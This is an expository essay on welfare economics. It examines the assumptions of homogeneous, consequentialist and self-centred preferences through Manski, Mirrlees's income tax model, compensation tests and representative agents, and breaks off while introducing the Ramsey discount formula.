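# Homogeneous, consequentialist and self-centred preferences in welfare economics: the assumptions and what follows from them

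## How welfare economics uses preferences, and the three assumptions

Welfare economics compares public policies, such as taxes, health programmes or limits on pollution, by how well they serve the people who live under them. Welfare economists mostly judge this by those people's own preferences, so one policy is better for a person than another if the person prefers what it leads to. To rank policies for a whole society, an economist therefore needs a description of each person's preferences and a rule for cases where people's preferences conflict.

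People's preferences vary and are hard to observe, so economists usually assume that everyone has the same preferences, that people value only outcomes and not how they come about, and that each person cares only about their own outcome. Each assumption has its own older literature. The economist Charles Manski brought the three together in *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), a paper that went through several versions that year. He describes the preferences that economists commonly assume as "homogeneous, consequentialist, and self-centered", and urges economists to work with the preferences people actually hold. The paper's title comes from the United States Constitution, which lists "the general Welfare" among the aims of government without defining it.

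The three assumptions are conveniences. The basic method of welfare economics works without any of them.

### From a policy to a ranking of policies

Suppose a government adopts policy $\varphi$, which leads to a social state $z_\varphi$, a full description of how things are for everyone. Each person $j$ ranks the possible social states, and a utility function $u_j$ represents this ranking by giving higher numbers to states that $j$ likes better. Utility here need not measure happiness or self-interest. If $j$ alone could pick the policy, $j$ would pick the one with the highest $u_j(z_\varphi)$.

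Nobody has that power in a democracy, and people disagree, so the economist adds a social welfare function $W$, a rule that turns everyone's utilities into one ranking of policies:

$$W[u_1(z_\varphi), u_2(z_\varphi), \dots, u_n(z_\varphi)]$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* connects this formula with the economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson, who worked on it in the 1930s and 1940s. Most applied work uses the utilitarian version, in which $W$ is the sum of the utilities. To be added, utilities have to measure how strongly each person prefers one state to another, not only how they rank them, and a unit of one person's utility has to be comparable with a unit of someone else's. Economists have wavered over whether such comparisons mean anything. Kenneth Arrow, the founder of modern social choice theory, wrote in 1951 that adding utilities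 made no sense, but in 1978, as Manski points out, he adopted the utilitarian viewpoint for the purposes of a paper.

The choice of $W$ can change which policy a planner prefers. Suppose one policy gives three people utilities of 4, 4 and 4, and another gives them 9, 3 and 2. A planner who adds up utilities prefers the unequal policy, by 14 to 12. A planner who looks only at the worst-off person prefers the equal one, by 4 to 2. (Many people attribute this rule to the philosopher John Rawls but, as Sen (1979) notes in *Equality of What?*, Rawls applied it to basic goods such as rights and income, not to utilities.) A planner who looks at the median person also prefers the equal policy, by 4 to 3. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) applies rules like this median one to health policy, against the background of an old complaint that the utilitarian sum is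 too sensitive to how intensely people want things.

A Pareto improvement is a change that some people prefer and nobody disprefers. Identifying one doesn't require adding up utilities across people, and any $W$ that rises with each person's utility will be higher after it. Neither of the two policies above is a Pareto improvement on the other, which is typical, because most policies hurt somebody. Whether a change counts as a Pareto improvement depends on what people care about. If a rich man finds a thousand pounds and nobody else's income changes, that is a Pareto improvement if everyone cares only about their own income, but not if even one neighbour dislikes the wider gap.

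### The three assumptions stated exactly

The definitions require a social state that divides into personal parts, $z = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$. Here $z_j$ is person $j$'s part (consumption, hours of work, health, how officials treat $j$) and $z_{-j}$ is everyone else's parts.

Preferences are self-centred when $u_j$ depends on $z$ only through $z_j$, so that no change confined to other people's lives makes $j$ better or worse off. Otherwise they are other-regarding, whether from altruism, dislike of inequality, concern for status, or spite. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, describes utility over one's own consumption alone as standard practice, and gives a convenient way to write down what the practice leaves out. In slightly altered notation:

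$$u_j(z) = s_j(z_j) + r_j(z_{-j})$$

The term $s_j$ covers $j$'s own outcome and $r_j$ covers everyone else's. Self-centred preferences are the case in which $r_j$ never changes. The neat sum has a price, however. It fits only people who do not care how their own luck lines up with other people's. Someone who hates to be poorer than the neighbours does care, because a bad year hurts more when next door has a good one. A looser form has room for that person too:

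$$u_j(z) = f_j[v_j(z_j), z_{-j}], \quad f_j \text{ increasing in } v_j$$

Economists call such preferences separable. Other people's lives may raise or lower $j$'s utility, but they do not change how $j$ ranks the bundles $j$ might consume.

Economists have not always said which kind of preference they meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is somewhat unclear in the economic parts of Arrow's 1951 book whether the preferences to be combined are people's tastes over their own consumption or their ethical views about who should have what.

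Preferences are homogeneous when everyone has the same function $u$: $u_j(z) = u(z_j, z_{-j})$ for every $j$. People may still differ in circumstances such as earning ability. The function must take the person's own part of the social state, $z_j$, as its first argument. If everyone instead attached the same number to every complete social state, they would agree about every policy, and there would be no differing preferences to combine.

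Having the same utility function is also a stronger condition than having the same ranking. In an example from Sen, a planner divides a fixed cake between a disabled person, A, and a "pleasure-wizard", B, who gets twice as much utility from any given amount. Both want more cake, so they rank slices identically. Let A's utility from an amount $x$ be $\sqrt{x}$ and B's be $2\sqrt{x}$, with 100 units to share. The sum of utilities is largest when one more crumb would add equally to either person's utility, which happens when A has 20 and B has 80, so the person who was worse off to begin with also gets the smaller slice. If both had the same function, the same rule would give them 50 each. Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity", because the utilitarian planner never aimed at equality, which resulted from the assumption that people are alike. When economists put homogeneous preferences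 into a utilitarian sum, then, they normally assume identical utility numbers as well as identical rankings.

The consequentialist assumption is that people care only about the outcomes in a social state, regardless of how they came about. In Manski's set-up, the state includes each person's fixed characteristics, the option they chose and the whole set of options they could have chosen from. More generally, one can divide a state into outcomes $o$ and a remainder $a$, made up of the acts, procedures and options that led to those outcomes. Person $j$'s preferences are consequentialist when $u_j(o, a) = u_j(o, a')$ for every $a$ and $a'$. A patient with such preferences is equally content with a given treatment, at a given level of health, whether she picked it from three alternatives or the hospital offered nothing else. Manski calls preferences concerning actions deontological, the philosophers'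 term for theories of duty.

Under this definition, an economist could make any preference consequentialist by counting things like "having had a choice" as outcomes. So the assumption restricts preferences only after the economist has fixed the list of outcomes. In tax research, the list is usually consumption and leisure.

None of these assumptions follows from the other two. Suppose two electricians earn the same wage, but one wants to work sixty hours a week for the money and the other wants to work thirty for the free time. If neither cares about other people or how the offer came about, only homogeneity fails. Now suppose each person in a village has utility equal to their own income plus a tenth of the average income of the others. Their preferences are identical and depend only on outcomes, but they are not self-centred. Finally, suppose every householder along a planned road wants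 proper compensation and wants an official to ask for their view before the decision, but does not care whether the official asks the neighbours. The householders' preferences are homogeneous and self-centred, but they are not consequentialist, because the same road and compensation are worth less to a householder whom nobody consulted.

People's actual attitudes tend to mix these concerns. For example, a citizen who wants the courts to give every defendant due process cares about both a procedure and strangers.

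### What the assumptions do not mean

Consequentialist preferences can be confused with consequentialism, the moral theory. Benicourt (2008), in *Amartya Sen's Misleading Conception of Utilitarianism*, quotes Sen's breakdown of utilitarianism into three elements. "Welfarism" makes the goodness of a state depend only on the utilities in it, "sum-ranking" adds those utilities up, and "consequentialism" requires that the goodness of the resulting state determine every choice. Consequentialism in this sense is a view about how people and governments ought to choose, whereas the assumption of consequentialist preferences describes what people want. Either can hold without the other. A strictly utilitarian government might rule over people who would rather lose a lawsuit fairly than win it by a bribe, and it would then count fair trials as a source of utility. A constitution might also bind a government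 to respect rights that its citizens, who care only about results, do not value for their own sake.

"Self-centred" means only that a person's ranking does not depend on other people, and it implies no moral criticism. A woman who gives up most of her salary for time to practise the cello can have self-centred preferences without being greedy. The assumption excludes ill will as well as goodwill, so a man who would pay to see his rival ruined does not have self-centred preferences. Marc Fleurbaey, whom Manski quotes, explains that economists usually ignore "feelings of altruism, jealousy, etc." so that the division of resources does not depend on who feels kindly or unkindly towards whom.

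Self-interested conduct also does not prove self-centred preferences. In an interview for the Institute for Policy Research's *What Does America Owe Its Citizens?* (2026), Manski observes that a person who would like a fairer society can do little alone in a population of 350 million. Such a person may look after their own affairs from day to day and still vote for redistribution.

Another confusion is between what $W$ depends on and what people's utilities depend on, and Manski disagrees with Amartya Sen on this point. Sen coined the word "welfarism" for judging social states only by the personal welfares in them, and called the approach "very restrictive". Manski, who prefers the term "personalist" for such a welfare function, says he is puzzled by this, because the economist's concept of utility "places no restrictions on what individuals seek to maximize". Some people may be liberal moral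 philosophers who want society to be just, others may favour discrimination against groups they dislike, and people may differ over whether future generations or animals matter. All of these preferences can enter $u_j$, and through it $W$.

Manski is right that an economist who uses a utilitarian sum has not thereby assumed that people are selfish, since the formula for $W$ does not require each $u_j$ to depend only on $z_j$. But Sen's complaint seems to have been mainly about whether anything except people's preferences should count, which is separate from whether those preferences are self-centred. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, treats the conditions that theorists impose on welfare judgements as ways of ruling out certain kinds of information. Welfarism in this sense requires, among other things, that if everyone is indifferent between two states, society must be indifferent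 too. Suppose that in one state the police have jailed a man without trial, in the other they have not, and every person's utility is the same in both. A welfarist has to call the two equally good. Manski can answer that if anybody minds the missing trial, utilities will not be the same. That answer works unless nobody minds, not even the prisoner, in which case Sen's planner could still take the missing trial into account and Manski's could not.

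They also use the word "utility" differently. In an earlier version of the paper, *What is the General Welfare?* (2025), Manski objects that Sen takes utilitarians to believe that people pursue their happiness in a self-centred way. Happiness was the standard of the classical utilitarian philosophers, and Benicourt collects passages in which Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick define the right action by the happiness of everyone it affects. She also quotes a later book in which Sen says that modern utilitarians often use "utility" to mean the fulfilment of desire or a representation of a person's choices. So Sen knew the sense that Manski relies on, and Manski's objection holds against a reader who forgets it.

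Manski's draft also raises a difficulty for basing welfare entirely on preferences. People may have views about $W$ itself, for instance that the planner should give extra weight to the worst-off. A planner could try to respect those views, but would then need another rule for combining them, and people might disagree about that rule too. Eventually somebody has to choose a rule that does not come from the population's preferences.

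### The optimal income tax model

The model in James Mirrlees's *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation* (1971) contains all three assumptions, and economists have built a large literature on it. It concerns how a government should design an income tax when it wants to redistribute but high taxes may discourage work. Each person has the utility function $u(x, y)$, where $x$ is consumption and $y$ is the share of available time spent working, so $1 - y$ is leisure. Utility rises with consumption and falls with work.

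People differ only in their ability $n$. Someone of ability $n$ who works for time $y$ supplies $ny$ units of labour, and if each unit earns one unit of consumption, $ny$ is also their gross income. The planner chooses a schedule $c$, under which a person who earns $q$ keeps $c(q)$ and pays $q - c(q)$ in tax. The marginal tax rate, the share of the next unit of income that goes in tax, is $1 - c'(q)$ wherever the schedule is smooth. Each person chooses the working time $y$ that maximises $u[c(ny), y]$.

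Let $x_n$ and $y_n$ be the choices of people of ability $n$, let $u_n$ be the utility they reach, and let the density $f(n)$ describe how common each ability is. The planner then looks for the schedule that maximises

$$W = \int G(u_n)\, f(n)\, dn$$

subject to the condition that people cannot together consume more than their labour produces. $G$ is an increasing function that the planner applies to each person's utility before adding up.

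A planner with full control could order the able to work long hours and then share out the product. *On the Specification of Models of Optimum Income Taxation* says the problem is "second best" because people must be allowed to choose their own labour supply, so the planner can't achieve as much as with full control. But the planner sees only incomes, not abilities. A person who can earn £20 an hour and works forty hours earns £800 a week, and so does a person who can earn £40 an hour and works twenty. A heavy tax on high earnings gives the second person a reason to keep working twenty hours. Mirrlees observes that if the planner completely equalised the social value of an extra pound across people, the tax would "completely discourage unpleasant work".

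Mirrlees assumes homogeneity explicitly: "Individuals have identical preferences". He acknowledges that tastes differ, but sets the differences aside on the grounds that they raise another kind of problem. With identical preferences and a fairly mild condition on $u$, he shows that people of higher ability never earn less than people of lower ability, whatever the tax schedule. The planner can therefore rank people's abilities by their incomes. If some people like free time more than others, this inference fails, because a low income may reflect either low ability or a taste for leisure.

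Preferences are self-centred because $u$ depends only on the person's own consumption and working time, so nobody in the model minds what anyone else has. Mirrlees also leaves out voluntary transfers, such as gifts, through which people might show concern for others. The model recommends redistribution even though nobody in it cares about equality, partly because an extra pound adds less to $u$ the more a person already consumes, and partly because $G$ gives additional weight to people with low utility if it flattens out as utility rises. Manski objects that researchers have chosen the curvature of $G$ themselves and have not measured how much the population cares about equality.

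Under the consequentialist assumption, the schedule $c$ affects people only through the consumption and leisure they end up with. Suppose parliament forbids anyone to earn more than £200,000 a year. A teacher who would never have earned close to that amount loses some options, but her consumption and working hours don't change. In Mirrlees's model, her utility doesn't change either, even if a real teacher would resent the ban.

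## Why economists make these assumptions

Economists often assume that people are alike, indifferent to one another and unconcerned with how things come about, though few believe it. The assumptions keep problems solvable, stand in for facts about tastes that are hard to discover, and prevent economists from explaining any behaviour just by supposing that people have a taste for it. Many economists also hoped to give policy advice without making moral judgements, which shaped how they treat preferences.

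### Keeping the problem solvable

If everyone has the same preferences, Mirrlees's planner can predict how a person will respond to any tax schedule from one number, their ability $n$. Mirrlees could therefore solve the problem by working from the least able person to the most able. If the taste for leisure also varied, the planner would need two numbers for each person. Assuming that preferences are self-centred and consequentialist simplifies the problem further, because nobody's choice of hours then depends on what their neighbours consume or on how the government arrived at the tax.

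Mirrlees called his paper an exploration and its utility function "a heroic abstraction". He concluded that the best tax schedule is "rather sensitive" to the spread of ability and to the preferences he assumed. In his calculations, a spread of ability that he thought realistic led to low tax rates, and almost everyone worked. With a much wider spread, tax rates were high and 27 per cent of people did no work.

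The effect of the assumed preferences is harder to see. In these calculations, Mirrlees measured utility by consumption multiplied by leisure, $x(1-y)$, where $y$ is the share of available time spent working. Suppose someone with no other income faces a flat tax and would take home $w$ if she worked all the available time. She consumes $wy$, so she chooses $y$ to maximise $wy(1-y)$, which gives $y = \tfrac{1}{2}$ whatever $w$ is. She therefore works half the time however high the tax is. Mirrlees's planner also provides an income to people who don't work, which does reduce hours. Mirrlees had expected his analysis to support high tax rates and was surprised that it did not, but he might have got a different answer if he had assumed different preferences.

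It makes sense to start with a simple model because it is tractable, but that is a poor reason to use one to set a real tax. Manski thinks economists should still regard optimal income tax theory as exploratory, even after more than fifty years. He accepts some simplification, and in his own work has used what he calls pragmatic welfare functions, partly because they keep the analysis manageable. But he worries that economists sometimes choose a convenient function because it justifies a policy they already favour.

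### What choices reveal about tastes

The obvious remedy is to infer people's preferences from how they respond to taxes. But theory alone doesn't settle even whether a tax makes people work more or less, as Robbins (1997) explained in *On the Elasticity of Demand for Income in Terms of Effort*, first published in 1930. Suppose a plumber earns £20 an hour, or a pound every three minutes, and takes home £800 for a forty-hour week. A 25 per cent tax cuts her pay to £15 an hour, or a pound every four minutes. If she lets her weekly income fall to £600, she still works forty hours. If she lets it fall further, she works less. But if she has a mortgage and wants to keep £700, she has to work nearly forty-seven hours.

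In Robbins's terms, a tax reduces work if the elasticity of demand for income in terms of effort is above one and increases it if below one. Economists now distinguish between a substitution effect, where the tax encourages people to take more leisure by making it cheaper, and an income effect, where it encourages them to take less by making them poorer. Falgueras‐Sorauren (2010), in *New Lights on the Robbinsian Theory of Work Supply*, credits Robbins with first applying this distinction to work.

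A common family of utility functions shows how much depends on tastes. In this family, which economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES), a single number $\sigma$ measures how readily a person swaps consumption for leisure. Someone with no other income and a take-home wage $w$ divides her time so that

$$\frac{y}{1-y} = k\,w^{\sigma-1}$$

where $k$ depends on how much she values consumption. A tax lowers $w$, so she works less if $\sigma$ is above one and more if it is below one. Mirrlees's $x(1-y)$ is the case in between, where $\sigma$ is exactly one.

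Economists have estimated these responses many times. Manski (2014), in *Identification of income–leisure preferences and evaluation of income tax policy*, found that recent studies disagree about the size of the effect but mostly agree that higher taxes reduce work. In the 1920s, Arthur Pigou and Frank Knight had asserted the opposite. Manski suspects that the modern consensus may come from the equations that researchers use. Leaving out other income, a typical one is

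$$\ln h_i = \beta + e \ln[w_i(1-t)] + \varepsilon_i$$

where $h_i$ is person $i$'s hours, $w_i$ is now the wage before tax and $t$ is the tax rate. The term $\varepsilon_i$ allows some people to work longer than others, but $e$ is the same for everyone, so everyone has to respond to a tax in the same direction and the same proportion. If some people actually work more when taxes rise and others work less, the estimate of $e$ may describe nobody.

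Manski asked what an analyst could learn by assuming only that people prefer more income and more leisure. In one of his examples, the existing tax takes 15 per cent of the first $50,000 and 25 per cent of the rest, and a proposed flat tax takes 20 per cent of everything. Both take $20,000 from someone who earns $100,000. Suppose a surgeon could earn up to $150,000 and chooses to earn $120,000 under the existing tax. The flat tax would leave her more at $120,000 than she has now, and less at any income below $100,000. She has already turned those lower incomes down, so she will not switch to them. But if she instead earned $80,000 under the existing tax, the analyst couldn't predict what she would do.

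He then simulated a population to see how much each further assumption adds. Its members pay 20 per cent on income up to $100,000 and 30 per cent above that. The analyst sees their wages and hours and has to predict the revenue from a flat 25 per cent tax. The correct answer is $9,211 per person.

| What the analyst assumes (each row adds to the one above) | Predicted revenue per person |
|---|---|
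| People prefer more income and more leisure | $593 to $18,969 |
| Within each of two broad wage groups, people at different wages have the same mix of preferences | $3,744 to $14,149 |
| Everyone's preferences belong to the CES family | $6,883 to $10,444 |
| Everyone in a wage group has the same $\sigma$ | None, because the data contradict the assumption |

The existing tax raises $7,652 per person, which lies inside even the narrowest range, so an analyst who accepted the first three assumptions still could not tell whether the reform would raise or lower revenue. The fourth assumption is closest to normal practice. It was false, because Manski had given his simulated people five different values of $\sigma$, yet he reports a contradiction only in the high-wage group, which was 3 per cent of the population.

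Manski concludes that "we lack the knowledge of preferences necessary to credibly evaluate income tax policies". His simulation is illustrative and does not show how wide the ranges would be for a real country. In it, the analyst also observes only one choice per person. Manski suggests observing the same people under several tax schedules or asking them what they would do, either of which would narrow the ranges.

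This difficulty helps to explain why economists assume homogeneous preferences, but not knowing people's tastes is no evidence that those tastes are the same. Economists who assume a particular pattern of differences face the same difficulty. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) praises behavioural economists for allowing preferences and mistakes to vary between people, but objects that they often treat the best policy as something a planner could work out, when the planner doesn't know how preferences and mistakes are related. Economists who assume neither homogeneity nor a particular pattern of differences will often have to give a range of answers.

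### Treating tastes as fixed and alike

Some economists have defended homogeneity as scientific discipline. If an economist says that one town has more concertgoers than another because its people like music more, the inquiry stops there. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that economists treat tastes like the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are "the same to all men". Economists would then explain differences in behaviour by looking for differences in prices and incomes.

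Stigler and Becker's method depends on a broad idea of price. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music people hear, the more they want to hear, which looks like a change in taste. Stigler and Becker suppose that people want musical appreciation, $M$, which they produce from listening time $t$ and musical training $S$. Listening adds to training, so a later hour produces more appreciation than an earlier one. This lowers the effective price of appreciation, so people consume more of it, although their utility function $U(M, Z)$, where $Z$ stands for everything else, has not changed. Stigler and Becker give similar accounts of heroin, advertising and fashion, and call differences in taste "a convenient crutch" for economists whose analysis has stalled.

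They say that economists should choose between the two views of taste by their "comparative analytical productivities", that is, by which one explains more. This makes their proposal a rule for explaining behaviour, and it doesn't follow that a planner should treat people as alike when judging their welfare. Suppose a city is deciding whether to close its concert hall. Two residents have the same $U$, but one has more training, so they value an hour of music differently:

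$$V_S(t, Z) = U[M(t, S), Z]$$

The city needs to know how much each of them would lose, whether an economist attributes the difference to taste or to training. Similarly, Mirrlees's model requires people to have identical preferences over consumption and working time, which identical preferences over deeper things like musical appreciation don't guarantee.

The argument does not support the assumption of self-centred preferences either. In Stigler and Becker's account of fashion, people all have the same preferences but are still affected by what others do. Everyone wants social distinction, and each person has less of it when others spend more on looking distinguished.

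Welfare economists have a further reason to consider differences in taste. *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* (2009) argues that welfare economics cannot do without tastes, because acceptable social arrangements have to reflect compromises between conflicting preferences. There is also some direct evidence that tastes differ. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), an experiment that borrowed Stigler and Becker's framework as well as their title, randomly varied people's opportunities and measured their confidence and their attitudes to risk and competition. It found considerable differences between people. Stigler and Becker could attribute these differences to people's histories, but a planner choosing a policy now would still have to take them into account.

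### The attempt to avoid value judgements

Economic theory included self-interest long before anyone wrote down an optimal income tax. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth declared that the first principle of economics is that every agent acts only from self-interest. He was also a utilitarian, and hoped for a "mécanique sociale" alongside celestial mechanics (d'Aspremont 1985, *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*). In 1920 Pigou limited the economics of welfare to satisfactions that people can relate to money, so economists compared social states by the goods and services in them. This helps explain why they came to consider so few kinds of outcomes.

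Pigou still compared one person's satisfaction with another's. In the 1930s Robbins insisted that such comparisons involve value judgements, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he explained in 1981 that he had never meant to dismiss them. Economists who wanted to do without them developed what they called the new welfare economics, which began from Pareto improvements and so offered little guidance on most policies. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks therefore proposed tests of hypothetical compensation, which nobody actually has to pay. A change passes Kaldor's test if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off. It passes Hicks's test if the losers could not have paid the gainers enough to give it up.

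For example, a council might plan a new road. The faster commute would be worth an extra £3,000 a year to each of 100 households with incomes of £150,000. The noise and the loss of a bus route would be as bad as losing £1,000 a year for each of 200 households with incomes of £15,000. The gains would come to £300,000 a year and the losses to £200,000. The road would pass Kaldor's test because the rich households could compensate the poor ones in full and have £100,000 left over. If the council built it and the rich households paid no compensation, the 200 poor households would be worse off.

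A utilitarian might well reject the road. If everyone's utility is the natural logarithm of income, each rich household gains about 0.020 and each poor household loses about 0.069, so the losses total 13.8 and the gains only 2.0. The road passes the compensation test because the test counts a pound equally whoever has it, which is itself a value judgement. If the rich households actually compensated the poor ones, the road would be a Pareto improvement and the council would not need the test.

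Kaldor's test can also give contradictory rankings, as Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Suppose Ann has two loaves and Ben has one bottle of wine in state A, while in state B Ann has one loaf and Ben has two bottles. Both would rather have a loaf and a bottle than two of the same thing. Starting from A, Ann could give Ben a loaf, which would leave her as well off as in B and him better off, so A ranks above B. Starting from B, Ben could give Ann a bottle, which would leave him as well off as in A and her better off, so B ranks above A.

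Economists still rely on hypothetical compensation when they add up what people would pay for a policy. In a review of criminal justice policy that Manski discusses, Dominguez-Rivera and Raphael acknowledge that this kind of analysis could lead economists to recommend moving police from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one. They defend it on the grounds that the gainers could compensate the losers, and suggest that policymakers consider fairness separately. Manski objects that they never explain how to combine fairness with the results of the analysis. Some analysts give more weight to a poor person's pound, but they have to choose the weights, which is the kind of judgement Kaldor and Hicks hoped to avoid.

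### Whose values count

Bergson, in 1938, and Samuelson, in 1947, made the value judgements explicit by stating them in a social welfare function. Samuelson thought economists could properly examine the consequences of different values "whether or not they are shared by the theorist". In a passage that d'Aspremont quotes, he compared stopping short of judgements between people to "pouring out a glass of water and then refusing to drink".

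This left open where the values should come from. In practice economists have mostly supplied them, and homogeneous preferences make that easy to overlook. If everyone has the same utility function, a planner can compare two people's utilities from their consumption and working hours alone, without having to defend the comparison. Manski quotes Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet, who acknowledge the role of values more openly. They hold that choosing a utility measure always involves values, so economists may as well treat utilities as "normative constructs". On this view, an economist could defend a common utility function as a way of treating people equally, but could no longer present it as a description of what people want.

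Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) distinguished a person's tastes, which concern their own consumption, from their values, which also include their standards of fairness or their wish to outdo others. He thought that the best social state depends on people's values, but that markets respond only to their tastes. He admitted that the line is blurred, since a person may enjoy a neighbour's well-kept lawn almost as much as their own. Many people feel that preferences about things that are none of one's business shouldn't count. Arrow did not dispute this, but pointed out that deciding which preferences are relevant is itself a value judgement. He said that a dislike of factory smoke on one's own land has the same formal structure as a dislike of other people's religion in a distant country.

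Nor do self-centred preferences make it easier to combine people's rankings. Arrow thought inconsistent social choices especially likely if people care only about their own consumption, leisure and saving. Let three people vote on how to divide £12, with each caring only about their own share:

| Division | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | £6 | £5 | £1 |
| Q | £1 | £6 | £5 |
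| R | £5 | £1 | £6 |

Two of the three voters prefer Q to P, two prefer R to Q, and two prefer P to R, so majority voting never settles on a division. These voters satisfy all three assumptions. A utilitarian planner can choose a division only by comparing how much each pound matters to each person.

Later economists regularly made welfare judgements but seldom discussed their basis. Atkinson, in *Economics as a Moral Science*, observed that they assumed either that everyone's interests coincide or that everyone accepts utilitarianism, and so could not recognise important differences in people's ethical views. In 2011 he called for a restoration of welfare economics, pointing out that none of the roughly 65 articles in the regular 2009 issues of the *American Economic Review* was about the criteria for judging welfare. He wanted economists to justify the ethical criteria behind their statements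 about welfare, and to keep re-examining those criteria as economics and moral philosophy developed.

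## When one set of preferences stands in for everyone's

Economists who accept that people differ may still use a single set of preferences to represent everyone. They can invent a consumer whose purchases match everyone's combined, or they can average what people want. Macroeconomists have long favoured the first method. Their models often contain one "representative agent", who earns the national income and does all the consuming. Manski notes that macroeconomists usually give this agent self-centred preferences over a single imaginary good. Economists use averages when they discount the future and value health. The damage from averaging depends on what they average and on whether everyone has to receive the same policy.

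### When a population behaves like one person

Suppose a government moves £100 from one household to another while prices stay the same. The first household spends £10 less on food and the second spends £40 more, so total food spending rises by £30. But total income hasn't changed, so a single consumer with that income would buy the same food as before. A population behaves like one person, however its income is divided, only if everyone would spend an extra pound in the same way.

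The economist Terence Gorman proved a precise version of this in 1953. An Engel curve shows how much of a good a person buys at each level of income, with prices fixed. Gorman showed that total demand depends only on prices and total income if and only if everyone's Engel curves are straight lines with a common slope. Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015), in *Revealed Preference and Aggregation*, write the preferences that produce such lines as

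$$v_k(p, y_k) = \frac{y_k - a_k(p)}{b(p)}$$

where $v_k$ is the highest utility that person $k$ can reach with income $y_k$ at prices $p$. The term $a_k(p)$ can differ between people, and economists often read it as the cost of necessities. The term $b(p)$ has to be the same for everyone. Person $k$ then buys this much of good $i$:

$$q_{ik} = \frac{\partial a_k}{\partial p_i} + \frac{1}{b}\frac{\partial b}{\partial p_i}\,(y_k - a_k)$$

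An extra pound of income raises $q_{ik}$ by $\frac{1}{b}\frac{\partial b}{\partial p_i}$, which is the same for everyone, so moving a pound between people leaves the total quantity of good $i$ unchanged.

People with different preferences can meet this condition. One family may need more heating than another, as long as both spend any extra income the same way. People with identical preferences can also fail to meet it. If everyone would spend 40p of an extra pound on food when poor and 10p when rich, their Engel curves bend, and redistribution changes total demand. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, describes his 1986 proof with Koch that total demand can respond to prices in nearly any way, even if people have identical preferences and almost identical incomes. Kirman thinks macroeconomists adopted the representative agent because they wanted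 models with a single stable equilibrium, which assumptions about individuals could not guarantee.

Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, say that Gorman's representative "almost never exists". They study a weaker kind, whose preferences may depend on how income is distributed. This kind always exists if people's preferences are homothetic, meaning that at given prices each person spends the same share of their income on each good, whether rich or poor. Suppose one person has £60,000 and always spends 20 per cent of it on food, and another has £20,000 and always spends 40 per cent. Their representative has £80,000 and spends 25 per cent on food. If a tax equalises their incomes, the representative spends 30 per cent. Although nobody's tastes have changed, an economist who kept the old representative would predict the wrong demand for food after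 the tax.

### A representative who disagrees with everyone

A representative consumer may match total purchases perfectly and still be a poor guide to welfare. Gorman called the representative "rather an odd chap", who might well be "radiantly happy when those he represents are miserable". Kirman reports a 1984 example by Michael Jerison in which the representative prefers one situation to another, although everyone represented prefers the second.

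In an invented example of this, Maya and Tom have equal incomes and buy only rice and beans. Each of three policies leads to different prices and incomes.

| Policy | Price of rice, beans | Income each | Maya buys (rice, beans) | Tom buys (rice, beans) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1, £2 | £20 | 16, 2 | 12, 4 | 28, 6 |
| B | £2, £1 | £17 | 1, 15 | 4, 9 | 5, 24 |
| C | £1, £1 | £15 | 13, 2 | 8, 7 | 21, 9 |

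Suppose a representative has their combined income and buys the totals. Under A, the representative has £40 and could have bought C's total for £39, so must prefer A to C. Under C, the representative has £30 and could have bought B's total for £29, so must prefer C to B. A consistent representative therefore prefers A to B.

Maya prefers A to C, because A gives her more rice and as many beans. Tom prefers C to B, because under C he could have bought his B basket and had £2 left. Suppose also that both prefer B to A. Their purchases are consistent with this, since neither could afford their B basket under A or their A basket under B. Maya then ranks the policies B, A, C, and Tom ranks them C, B, A. The representative ranks A above C because of Maya's gain and C above B because of Tom's, and therefore ranks A above B, although Maya and Tom both prefer B. As with Kaldor's compensation test,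 the problem comes from adding up money across gainers and losers.

In Jerison's original example, less than 0.5 per cent of total income would have been enough to make the representative agree with the real consumers. In *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, Jerison (1997) constructed an example with a much larger disagreement, in which the price of a good doubles and the real consumers need 56 per cent more total income than the representative to be compensated. This example relies on a good that people buy more of when its price rises, which is rare. Jerison also showed that the disagreement must be small when the representative's preferences are homothetic, as they are in most macroeconomic models. For instance, Robert Lucas calculated in 1987 that a representative American would give up 42 per cent of initial consumption to raise its growth from 3 to 6 per cent a year. Jerison's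 result rules out this kind of disagreement as the explanation for that surprising figure.

So representatives who disagree strongly with everybody are probably uncommon. It is much more common for a policy to help some people and hurt others, and a representative can't show that. A policy may also affect only some people's behaviour. Kirman cites Kupiec and Sharpe's model of a rule on how much of their own money investors must put up when they borrow to buy shares. The rule constrained only some investors, so the representative who had matched the market before no longer matched it afterwards.

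### One discount rate for everyone

A representative agent in a model of the long run needs a discount rate, the annual rate at which a future benefit loses value when judged from today. Economists often build it from the Ramsey formula, named after the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey:

$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

Here $\delta$ is pure impatience, $g$ is the growth rate of consumption, and $\eta$ measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. The value of $g$ is a forecast, but $\delta$ and $\eta$ depend on preferences or ethical views, and people differ over both.

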